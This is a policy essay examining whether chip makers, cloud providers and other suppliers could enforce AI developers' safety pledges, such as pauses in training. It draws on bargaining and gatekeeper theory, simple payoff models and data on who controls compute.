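# Enforcing AI developers' commitments through their chip, cloud and other infrastructure suppliers

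## What it means to hand enforcement to a supplier

A small number of companies, the developers, train the most advanced AI models. They have publicly promised that if a model turns out to be dangerous, they will test it before release, guard it against theft and, in some cases, stop training until better safeguards exist. They also depend, to varying degrees, on other companies for compute (the computing capacity used to train and run models) and for the buildings, electricity and loans behind it. Supplier enforcement is the idea that these suppliers should hold developers to their promises by withholding supply from any developer that breaks one.

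Suppose a developer promises to pause training if a model becomes able to help someone with an undergraduate science degree build a biological weapon. Its own tests then indicate that its newest model can do this. The safeguards are not ready, but a rival is weeks from releasing a comparable model, and the developer keeps training.

If a developer keeps training a model after a test result that should have triggered its promised pause, its board could stop the run, but the board may well have approved the decision to continue. Employees can object or resign. Customers will probably not hear about the test result. A government can step in if a law covers the conduct, but a company's promise to pause is not a law. The company that rents the developer its chips can end the training run by switching the machines off, though its contract may not allow this.

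In this case the promise to pause is the *commitment*. A *supplier* is any company whose goods or services the developer needs, including the chip maker, the power company, the lender and the *cloud provider*, which rents out compute that it continues to own and operate. The *trigger* is the defined event that entitles or obliges a supplier to act, here the continued training of a model past the threshold. The *determination* is the formal finding that the trigger occurred. A trigger can easily occur without a prompt determination. A model might cross the threshold in March, but nobody with the authority to declare it might know until September, or the one person with that authority might choose not to investigate. The *sanction* is the supplier's response, which can range from refusing new capacity to full suspension.

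A supplier that can stop misconduct in this way is a *gatekeeper*, a term lawyers use for auditors and banks whose cooperation a wrongdoer needs. Because the supplier neither made the promise nor received it, its action is *third-party enforcement*. If the supplier chooses not to use its right, that is a *waiver*. A supplier that earns billions from the developer has an obvious reason to grant one.

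### How developers' promises have fared

An outside enforcer is needed only if developers don't reliably keep their promises. The most systematic evidence on whether they do concerns the commitments that the White House obtained from seven companies in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which let anyone who steals them run it), but they did not include a promise to pause.

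*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on each. Two of the researchers independently made all 480 judgements. They agreed on 363, about three quarters, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The researchers counted only material that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The mean was about 53%, and Nvidia, the chip maker, scored 50%.

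The protection of model weights did worst, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. (Elsewhere in the paper the same average appears as 22.9%, which cannot be right on the researchers' own count. With three indicators, eleven companies at zero and none with full marks, the most the group could score is 10 points out of 48, or 20.8%. The 17% figure corresponds to 8 points.)

A zero means that the search found insufficient public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, so these numbers are not a rate of broken promises. Only one of the eight commitments required the companies to publish anything, and a company may have good security reasons for not disclosing how it guards its weights. Some of the zeros also went to companies that largely do not develop models, for which the commitment made little sense. On the other hand, the scoring was lenient. Wang and colleagues gave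 credit for minimal steps even where a company's other conduct suggested the opposite, and every company earned the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which companies have a commercial reason to do anyway. The study does show that, almost a year and a half after the first companies signed, a careful outsider with access to everything the companies had chosen to publish could not tell whether they had kept many of their promises, and neither could a supplier that relied on public documents.

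Anthropic's pledge to pause is much closer to the imagined case, and the company withdrew it before ever having to keep it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy tied safeguards to capability thresholds. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran its ability to comply with its safety procedures.

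The pledge was weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, trace an escape clause through the policy's versions. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor on course to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Many readers still thought the pledge was binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite at Anthropic, accepts in Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company is responsible for that impression, but adds that it could always revise the policy.

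Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 24 February 2026, drops the pledge. The main reason the company gives is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses and the rest do not, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic's announcement of the new version (2026) also describes a problem with the thresholds. The company's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is poor evidence that the risk is high. An extensive laboratory trial did not settle the question either. So in the real version of the case at the start of this section, the developer might sincerely not know whether it had reached the threshold.

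Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that could dramatically accelerate research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. That commitment lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor at that level of capability can show strong safeguards and Anthropic's fall short of theirs. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated staff member, normally judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed, and the board approves changes to the policy. Anthropic therefore makes the commitment, judges whether it applies and can change it. The changelog in the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions in under five months. Those that Anthropic has explained look mostly minor,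 and one strengthened outside review.

On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short of the letter of its first policy. In one, it completed a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. The company said the delay had improved the evaluations, and it extended the interval to six months. The change is probably sensible, and the three-day delay harmed nobody. But Anthropic found its own breach, judged it harmless and rewrote the term, which few lenders would let a borrower do with a repayment date.

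Karnofsky would object to the comparison. He thinks binding commitments about a fast-changing technology are harder to get right than he once believed, and that a bad one pushes a company into a lot of work that does little for safety. He also does not think Anthropic should slow down alone while others continue. Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the policy rewrite but came to largely accept the reasons for it, because they think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make a commitment it will not follow. They also report that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. An outside enforcer would strengthen that incentive if the developer still decided when a threshold had been crossed, because each honest declaration would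 put the developer's compute at risk.

The most recent promises give no outsider the power to enforce them. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator is also to assess the controls, and an independent board committee is to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

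Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. According to the National Law Review's analysis, it sets no penalties, gives no agency the job of supervising compliance, does not define who counts as an independent auditor, and does not require the companies to publish the audits. It also does not specify what a board committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law later.

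Nvidia's signature matters here because Nvidia sells chips to other developers. But it signed the same text as everyone else, which covers controls on companies' own frontier models. None of the four layers gives Nvidia a say over what its customers do or requires it to stop selling to a customer that ignores its auditor. The chief executives of Microsoft, a large cloud provider, and AMD, another chip maker, attended the meeting but did not sign. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, did not sign either.

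### What can punish a breach today

The scaling policies relied on reputation from the start. Karnofsky describes the original hope as modest: companies would work to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had publicly linked to safety. There is some evidence that this reputational pressure has an effect. Anthropic credits its policy with driving the development of the filters that block weapons-related content in its models, and Karnofsky thinks the company would not be as robust against misuse as it is now without a policy very much like it. These are insiders' judgements about their own work, but they are specific, and Karnofsky is open about the efforts he thinks went less well.

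Building a filter is expensive, though, and pausing while rivals train is far more so. When Anthropic dropped the pledge, the immediate penalty was criticism. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any developer's safety promises. Reputational damage also depends on people noticing the change. Anthropic announced its change and published its reasons; a company that kept its pledge on the website and quietly ignored it might have suffered less damage, at least for a while.

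The most readily available legal tool in the United States is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets the commission act against deceptive practices in commerce. The commission must show that a statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, on a point that matters to their decisions. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. A developer that advertised a pause policy to its customers while knowingly training past the policy's threshold could plausibly violate Section 5.

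The law fits such pledges poorly. A developer makes a pledge to pause to the public at large, and the commission would have to show that it mattered to people choosing a product. A company that makes a promise honestly and later withdraws it openly has not obviously deceived anyone, so the commission probably could not act against a revision like Anthropic's. Penalties also tend to come late. For a first deceptive statement, the commission can usually obtain an order about future conduct but not a fine, which comes if the company violates the order. Facebook settled with the commission over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion for violating that settlement in 2019. The commission can ask a court for an injunction sooner, but it must first learn of the breach, and private citizens cannot sue under the Act if the commission does not act.

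California has gone somewhat further. A state law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This makes a developer's own commitments legally enforceable. But a developer may amend its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons, and $1 million is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

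### Enforcing a promise and enforcing a rule

A supplier that holds a developer to its own promise, rather than to a rule somebody else wrote, has to compare the developer's conduct with the text of the promise. It doesn't need its own theory of how dangerous AI is. The developer can hardly complain that the standard is unreasonable, because it chose the words. But a developer that promised nothing gives suppliers nothing to enforce, and one that expects them to enforce every line will write fewer lines, or vaguer ones. Anthropic's rewrite suggests that developers face pressure to promise less even when no outsider enforces their promises.

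A rule binds developers whether or not they agreed to it, and they cannot change it when it becomes inconvenient. It has to come from someone with the authority to make rules, which in practice means a government, so a supplier that enforces it is doing the government's work. The usual reason given for having the supplier do this work instead of the government is that the supplier already controls something the developer needs, but that doesn't show that the supplier would judge breaches well.

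The distinction is not always sharp. SB 53 turns a self-written document into a legal duty, and a supplier could hold a developer to its policy as it stood when they signed their contract, so that later revisions would not loosen it. Anthropic objected to pausing *alone*, and a supplier that sells to several rivals could in principle hold all of them to matching promises, which no single developer can do. A proposal to tie chip sales to safety commitments dates from 2023, and researchers have since described four roles for cloud providers, including enforcement.

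A supplier's power to enforce can come from a contract, a statute or the hardware itself. The developer can agree in its supply contract that the supplier may reduce or suspend service when a stated trigger occurs. A legislature can authorise or require suppliers to refuse service to a developer in breach. Or the chip maker can build in a function that verifies how a chip is running or limits what it can do, so that a sanction no longer depends on someone at the supplier deciding at the time to cut off a very large customer.

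## When an outside enforcer makes a promise credible

A promise to pause is credible if outsiders expect that, even when the pause becomes expensive, the developer will be better off keeping the promise than breaking it. Good intentions help, but outsiders can't inspect them, and the people who have them may leave the company. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) described how a person can also make a claim believable by changing his own incentives, where the other side can see it, so that the claim becomes true.

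His example is a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that he won't go above $16,000. Saying so achieves little, so he first makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet has to believe him, so the buyer has improved his bargaining position by limiting his own choices.

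A developer makes a similar bet when it signs a contract that lets its cloud provider suspend it for a breach. It can still break its promise, but it may then lose access to its compute.

Schelling's buyer binds himself to get a better deal at the seller's expense. A developer may instead bind itself so that others will trust it, a case Schelling treats separately. He calls a company's legal "right" to be sued "the power to make a promise", because a company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money. A developer that nobody can sanction would similarly struggle to convince its rivals that it will pause if they do.

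The recipient of a promise can normally release the person who made it. A public pledge has no particular recipient, so in practice the developer releases itself, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Supplier enforcement lets a supplier hold the developer to its pledge, but the supplier may be persuaded to release the developer. Schelling noticed the same weakness in his example of a buyer who bets a third party that he won't pay above a certain price. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet.

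Economists call the stake in such an arrangement a hostage, meaning something valuable that a party will lose if it cheats. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, distinguishes credible threats, which are one-sided attempts to gain an advantage over a rival, from credible commitments, which are reciprocal acts that protect a relationship and support exchange. A hostage can deter cheating and compensate the victim. A company's willingness to offer one can also be evidence that it intends to keep its promise, since a company planning to cheat would rather not offer one.

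Compute is an unusual hostage because switching it off hurts the developer and loses the supplier a customer, but doesn't compensate the people whom the breach put at risk. The arrangement also lacks the reciprocity that Williamson describes, unless the supplier puts up something of its own. The developer has exposed itself to the supplier, but the supplier has given no guarantee that it will use its power when it should, and only then.

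### When a gatekeeper works

Lawyers have thought about the supplier's side of this for longer than AI researchers have. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined when the law should hold gatekeepers liable for misconduct that they could have stopped. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes his four conditions:

1. There is "serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter".
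2. There are "missing or inadequate private gatekeeping incentives".
3. The gatekeepers "can and will prevent misconduct reliably", whatever the wrongdoers would prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeepers "to detect misconduct at reasonable cost".

Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent third parties. For example, a hospital could lose access to an AI developer's model if a supplier suspended the developer's whole account.

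The first condition is the hardest for supplier enforcement to meet. In *Individuals as Gatekeepers*, Hu (2021) applies Kraakman's framework to the misuse of personal data and observes that direct penalties work badly on wrongdoers who are hard to find or have few assets. They work better on established organisations, which have reputations to protect, money to pay fines and employees who might report wrongdoing. Frontier developers are established organisations, so anyone who wants suppliers to police them should explain why a larger fine would not be enough.

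One reason to enforce commitments through suppliers rather than fines is that a supplier can stop a training run that is still going on, while a fine arrives after the conduct. This argument covers only breaches that need the supplier's machines to continue. If a developer has already released a dangerous model for anyone to download, its cloud provider can punish the developer but cannot undo the release. A weaker reason is that the law often caps fines, as California's SB 53 does at $1 million. Kraakman counted limits on penalties among the reasons direct deterrence fails, but a legislature willing to conscript suppliers could presumably raise the cap instead.

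The second condition is easy to satisfy because a supplier that profits from a developer has little reason of its own to cut it off. The paper *Compliance Gatekeepers* describes a related problem with the outside advisers whom companies pay to check their legal compliance. The insiders who hire these advisers don't want strict checks, and the advisers keep their revenue by encouraging high expectations while going easy on the client. A cloud provider sells compute, not compliance checks, but it also earns more if it finds nothing wrong.

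Whether the third condition holds depends on how easily a developer can replace a supplier, which the next section examines. Whether the fourth holds depends on how much the supplier has to find out for itself. Kraakman distinguished "bouncers", who refuse to deal with parties that fail a simple test, from "chaperones", who monitor a client closely over a long relationship. A cloud provider that suspends a developer after somebody else has made a formal determination is a bouncer. If it had to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, it would be a chaperone, and would need expertise that a company renting out servers may not have.

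Zittrain's history also shows how liability can discourage gatekeepers from monitoring voluntarily. In 1991 a court cleared the online service CompuServe of liability for a defamatory newsletter because the court believed (wrongly, Zittrain says) that CompuServe could not screen what people uploaded. In 1995 a New York court treated a competitor, Prodigy, as a publisher with greater responsibility for its users' posts because Prodigy did screen them. The court acknowledged that Prodigy might prefer to screen less in response. Congress later overrode the decision, but a compute supplier could have a similar incentive not to look for breaches if it were liable only for those it knew about.

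### A model of the developer and the supplier

A small model shows how these conditions fit together. Suppose a developer gains *G* by breaking its promise and loses *L* if its supplier sanctions it. Let *p* be the probability that someone detects the breach and formally declares it, and *q* the probability that the supplier then acts. A developer that cares only about its expected profit keeps the promise if

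*p* × *q* × *L* > *G*.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that *G* is $2 billion, *L* is $10 billion and *p* is 0.5. Breaking the promise then costs the developer an average of 5*q* billion dollars, which exceeds *G* only if *q* is above 0.4. If the developer thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that its supplier will act, it breaks the promise.

A supplier's willingness to act can only partly make up for weak detection. If *p* falls to 0.2, even a supplier that is certain to act imposes an expected loss of only 2, which equals the gain. The expected loss is also 2 if *p* stays at 0.5 but the developer can replace the lost compute so quickly that *L* is only 4.

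The supplier has its own calculation to make. If it does nothing after a declared breach, it pays a penalty *F* and suffers a reputational loss *R*. If it acts, it loses its profit margin on the developer's business, *M*, and bears an expected liability *W* in case a court later finds the suspension wrongful. It acts only if

*F* + *R* > *M* + *W*.

Let *M* be 1, and let *W* and *R* each be 0.5.

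| Situation | Cost of doing nothing (*F* + *R*) | Cost of acting (*M* + *W*) | What the supplier does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for inaction | 0.5 | 1.5 | Nothing |
| No penalty, but legal immunity for suspending | 0.5 | 1.0 | Nothing |
| A penalty of 2 for inaction | 2.5 | 1.5 | Suspends the developer |

On these numbers, giving the supplier a right to suspend changes nothing, and neither does protecting it from lawsuits when it uses that right. The penalty for inaction has to exceed 1 before the supplier acts. The developer can do this sum too. In the first two situations it expects *q* to be zero, and it breaks its promise however large *L* is. (Taken literally, the model makes *q* either zero or one. A value in between describes a developer that isn't sure how its supplier will add up the costs.)

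*F* is also an expected value. If the authorities would notice the supplier's inaction only half the time, the nominal penalty must be 4 to have an expected value of 2. Somebody must therefore monitor the supplier, so handing enforcement to suppliers reduces the government's work but doesn't eliminate it. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo describes agencies that already require large firms to write inspection rights into their contracts with other businesses and to punish any violations they find. He thinks this is a promising tool for regulators who are short of resources, but warns that a badly designed scheme would give firms broad, unaccountable authority.

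The supplier could also use a smaller sanction. In Schelling's comparison with foreign aid, ending all aid to a country would hurt both governments so much that the recipient may not take the threat seriously, while a small cut for each small misuse of funds is believable. Suppose the supplier can withdraw any fraction of the developer's capacity, and that *L*, *M* and *W* shrink in proportion while *R* stays at 0.5. With no legal penalty, the supplier will willingly impose up to a third of the full sanction, because at that point its costs reach 0.5. Deterring the developer takes more than 40% of the full sanction, so no sanction the supplier would willingly impose is large enough.

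The gap is small, though. At 45% of the full sanction, a penalty above about 0.18 is enough to get the supplier to impose it, whereas full suspension required a penalty above 1. Better detection can also close the gap. If *p* rises to 0.7, a 30% sanction deters the developer, and the supplier imposes it without any penalty. I would not rely on the exact figures, and the assumption about *R* is shaky, since critics might see a 30% cut as a token gesture and blame the supplier anyway. But partial sanctions and better detection both look like easier ways to make the threat believable than very large penalties on suppliers.

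### Why both sides would rather waive

So far the supplier and the developer have not negotiated with each other. Suppose the penalty for inaction is 2, the developer has broken its promise, and someone has formally declared the breach. The supplier gains only 1 by suspending the developer rather than doing nothing, while the developer would lose 10 if suspended. If the developer pays the supplier 5 not to suspend it, both are better off.

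In general the two sides gain from a waiver whenever

*L* + *M* + *W* > *F* + *R*.

Here the left side is 11.5 and the right side is 2.5, so the developer and supplier have 9 to share. The developer can pay the supplier without it looking like a bribe, by placing a larger order or accepting a higher price next year. Schelling points out that people who cannot easily pay each other for a concession often make a concession on another matter instead.

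A deal of this kind doesn't necessarily destroy deterrence. Breaking the promise gains the developer 2 and carries a one-in-two chance of a declaration, so the payment has to exceed 4 to deter it. If the two sides split the 9 evenly, the developer pays 5.5. Its expected cost is then 2.75, so it would have kept its promise. If the developer is such an important customer that it pays only 1, its expected cost is 0.5, and it gains by breaking the promise.

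Even if the payment is high, a developer with enough to gain from continuing will pay the supplier and keep training, and the people at risk will get neither the pause nor the money. In the even split, the supplier collects 5.5 and loses 2.5 in penalties and reputation, so it ends up 3 better off than if the developer had kept its promise, which makes it a strange enforcer to rely on.

Schelling pointed out that once a threat has failed to deter, it no longer serves a purpose, and both sides have an interest in not carrying it out. A promised pause differs in that stopping the training run can still prevent harm. But most of that benefit goes to the public, which takes no part in the negotiation.

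A large enough penalty would make the deal unattractive, but with these numbers *F* would have to exceed 11, compared with 1 when nobody offers the supplier a deal. It seems more practical to prevent the developer and supplier from waiving the right to suspend on their own, which the contract can partly do. A regulator, an independent trustee or other developers that have made matching promises could hold a veto over any waiver. A rival developer would be expensive to buy off because it gains from the suspension, but for the same reason it might refuse a waiver even when the alarm is false.

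Schelling also suggests that someone who makes the same bet with many people will find it hard to renegotiate with all of them. He imagines institutions that specialise in holding other people's commitments, whose business would depend on "a reputation for never renegotiating". A body that enforced promises for a whole industry might acquire such a reputation. A cloud provider with two or three frontier customers probably won't, because each customer matters too much to it.

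The parties can waive a penalty without saying so by agreeing that no violation occurred. Schelling warns that if a threat depends on a vague limit, both sides will share an interest in deciding that the limit has not been reached. He recommends tying threats to visible acts, even somewhat arbitrary ones, such as carrying a weapon rather than using it. A trigger such as "the developer started a training run without filing a test report" is harder to explain away than "the model is dangerous", but it will sometimes lead to punishment for a harmless omission.

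### Promises between rival developers

The model above includes the developer's rivals only as one reason why breaking the promise is profitable. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models the race between developers directly and examines what happens if they can promise each other to be safe.

Two teams compete over about a hundred rounds to build a dominant AI system. A safe team pays for safety precautions in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team skips them and moves at a higher speed *s*. The first to finish wins a prize far larger than anything it earned along the way, and teams that finish together share it. A team that skipped precautions in every round loses everything to a disaster with probability *r*.

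Because the prize is so large, the other income hardly matters. Payoffs here are measured in units of the prize per round at safe speed. Two safe teams get ½ each. Two unsafe teams get (1 − *r*) × *s*/2 each, because they finish *s* times as fast but lose everything with probability *r*. An unsafe team racing a safe one gets (1 − *r*) × *s*, and the safe team gets nothing. Both teams are therefore better off if both are safe than if both are unsafe whenever *r* > 1 − 1/*s*.

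But that is not enough to make safety spread. Han and colleagues assume that teams tend to copy whichever behaviour is more successful. In a large population, the behaviour that does better against an even mix of safe and unsafe opponents wins out. The payoffs against the two kinds of opponent add up to ½ for safety and (1 − *r*) × 3*s*/2 for cutting corners, so safety wins out only if *r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

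With *s* at 1.5, the value Han and colleagues use in most of their calculations, the two thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Below 33%, the teams do better on average if both take the risk. Between the thresholds they face a dilemma, because cutting corners takes over even though both teams would prefer that both were safe. Above 78%, safety spreads without help.

The paper then lets the teams pledge before the race to be safe. The pledge takes effect only if both teams make it. If one of them then cheats, the other can slow it down but loses some speed itself, or an outside institution can slow the cheat without slowing the honest team. A team that openly refuses to pledge faces no punishment. In the main calculations, the sanction cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, a drastic reduction somewhat like the effect of a supplier withdrawing compute.

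When the risk is low, teams that refuse the pledge and cut corners come to dominate. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, teams that pledge, keep their word and punish cheats do best. At higher risks, most teams are safe without any pledge. Han and colleagues regard each of these outcomes as the desirable one for its zone. Punishing all corner-cutting, whether or not a team had pledged, can also suppress risk-taking where the teams as a group would benefit from it. Punishment by an outside institution produces similar results to punishment by the other team, but it is less effective in the dilemma zone if the sanction is half as strong.

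Refusing to pledge gives a team no advantage in the lower part of the dilemma zone, because teams that keep their pledges are careful only with partners who have also pledged. They cut corners against a refuser, so the refuser never gets a slow, careful rival to overtake. The sanction is meant to stop teams from faking the pledge. When punishing a cheat slows the honest team as much as it slows the cheat, some cheats survive. A supplier faces the same difficulty when it would lose too much by suspending a developer.

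The model favors enforcement by assuming that everyone can see who cheated, the outside institution always acts, and nobody negotiates after the breach, so *p* and *q* above are both 1. It also assumes that a disaster destroys only the winnings of the team that caused it, so "collectively preferred" means best for the racing teams and leaves out everyone else. This is a large omission for a technology that could help someone make a pathogen, and counting the public's losses would shrink the range in which risk-taking looks desirable. Han and colleagues expect the same qualitative results with more than two teams. The analysis is theoretical and uses no data from actual companies.

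They also suggest that ordinary contracts could enforce such pledges without much new legal machinery. This is more plausible for a contract between rivals than for one between a supplier and its customer, because an honest rival gains when a cheating one slows down, whereas a supplier loses a sale.

### Why a developer might agree

A developer's best reason to accept an enforcer is that its rivals would accept one too. Anthropic complained that its old pledge might have required it to pause alone. Schelling describes two drivers on a collision course. If one speeds up until he can no longer stop, the other has to give way. A developer that binds itself to pause whatever its rivals do puts itself in the second driver's position.

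He also describes a game in which both players do better if both hold back, but each can gain by cheating when the other holds back. If the players take turns, only one of them needs to be able to make a binding promise, because the other can then safely go first. If they move at the same time, both need to be able to make one. Developers train their models at the same time and mostly in private, so a binding promise from one of them is unlikely to be enough.

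Developers have shown that they will sign promises together, though accepting the same sanction is much harder than signing the same text. Wang and colleagues note that 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Samsung Electronics and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, as well as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also large cloud providers.

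Medieval rulers who hoped to attract foreign merchants had to convince them that they and their goods would be safe. *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, by Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, argues that rulers had reason to encourage merchants to form guilds, because a well-organised guild could punish a ruler who broke his promises, which made those promises credible. Trade rose when guilds formed, which counts against the rival explanation that they were simply cartels, since cartels should have reduced it. Some of the guilds that outlived their usefulness did later turn into something like cartels, a risk to consider before organising a developer's suppliers.

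Investors and employees might also value a binding promise, though this is more speculative. An investor with stakes across the industry may worry that one reckless company will cause a disaster or a public backlash, while an investor in a single developer may mostly see the promise as a new risk of losing $10 billion. Employees who joined a company because of its safety promises might be more willing to stay if the company could not quietly drop them.

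For either group, the offer to accept a sanction is informative only if it costs an honest company less than a dishonest one, and this depends on how often the enforcer makes mistakes. Let *e* be the probability that someone wrongly declares an innocent developer to be in breach. If *e* is 0.1 and the supplier always acts, an honest developer expects to lose 1 by accepting the arrangement, while one that plans to cheat expects to lose 5. That is a useful difference, but $1 billion is a lot to pay for being believed. False alarms weaken deterrence too, because a developer that may lose its compute anyway has less reason to behave. The condition for keeping the promise becomes

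(*p* − *e*) × *q* × *L* > *G*,

and *q* now has to be above 0.5 instead of 0.4.

Executives may have a more personal reason to give up control. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver cannot operate the alarm and lock, and bank vaults with time locks. Threatening the driver or the clerk is pointless because neither can do what the robber wants. A chief executive who had given up control could truthfully tell investors demanding that training continue that the decision was not hers.

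But an outside enforcer also makes it harder for the developer to depart from its promise in an emergency. If the promise turns out to be badly written, as Holden Karnofsky fears such promises often will be, the developer has to follow it anyway or ask someone else's permission to depart from it. The supplier could also use its enforcement power to threaten the developer. Schelling observes that an extortionate threat is much more useful when someone can attach it to an ordinary negotiation, and the developer and its cloud provider regularly negotiate over prices and capacity. A supplier that trains competing models has a further motive to find a breach.

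A purely voluntary arrangement will mostly attract developers that expect to keep their promises. The developer most likely to break a promise has the most to lose by signing. In Han and colleagues' model, that developer signs because its rivals refuse to be careful unless it signs too. This works only if the reluctant developer would rather everyone be careful than everyone race.

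## How much power suppliers have over developers

The model above assumed that a suspended developer would lose $10 billion. A real developer's loss depends on how much compute the supplier can take away and how quickly the developer can find more. A cloud provider can stop a training run within minutes, but if a chip maker refuses every new order, the run will continue on the chips the developer already has.

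Suppliers have this power partly because chips are physical goods. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) points out that chips can be kept from a particular user, which is much harder with data or algorithms. Suppliers also have power because very few companies make advanced chips or the machines that produce them.

### Who can withhold what

The times in this table are rough, and they assume that no contract or law prevents the supplier from acting.

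| Supplier | What it can withhold | How soon the developer feels it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Running machines and future capacity | At once |
| Data-centre owner | A working site, or one under construction | At once for a working site, months or years for a new one |
| Power company | Electricity, or a new grid connection | At once for a working site, months or years for a new one |
| Chip maker | Future deliveries, software updates and support | After some months |
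| Foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) | Chips, but only by cutting off the chip maker | Later still, and other customers feel it too |
| Lender | Money for new capacity | After months or years |
| Cloud marketplace | Sales to the cloud provider's customers | At once for revenue, with no direct effect on training |

The companies at the start of the chip supply chain dominate their markets but have trouble singling out one developer. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) names Nvidia as the market leader in graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common AI chips), Taiwan's TSMC as the dominant foundry, and the Dutch company ASML as the only producer of a machine essential for making the most advanced chips. TSMC makes chips for Nvidia rather than OpenAI, so to punish OpenAI it would have to cut off Nvidia and all of Nvidia's customers,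 or persuade Nvidia to act.

Nvidia is only one step closer to developers. Its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. The largest owners of its chips are Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their Nvidia chips from other companies, so Nvidia could deny them chips only by controlling whom its customers rent to.

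The cloud providers have the most direct control. Epoch AI estimates that the same five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) adds that cloud partners own nearly all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud provider CoreWeave. Anthropic relied on Amazon and Google in 2025, and this year it added CoreWeave and SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI.

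A specialist cloud provider can switch off a customer's machines as fast as Microsoft can, but it may depend on that customer for much of its income. CoreWeave's two largest customers provided 45% and 20% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI is almost certain that they were Microsoft and OpenAI. If so, CoreWeave would put a fifth of its revenue at risk by suspending OpenAI. Anthropic has also agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two smaller companies, Nscale and Lambda, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. (An S-1 is the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic's became public in October 2026, so outsiders know far more about its suppliers than about OpenAI's.)

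Data-centre owners and power companies have leverage mainly over a developer's growth. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites a twenty-year lease with the data-centre company TeraWulf for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, which TeraWulf will deliver across 2027 and 2028. TeraWulf could delay that capacity, but it can't shut down machines it doesn't yet house. A power company that disconnected a working data centre would stop everything inside once the backup power ran out, including other tenants' work. It can be more selective with new sites, which need a grid connection. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that in June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. Those rules deal with access and cost and weren't written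 with developers' safety promises in mind.

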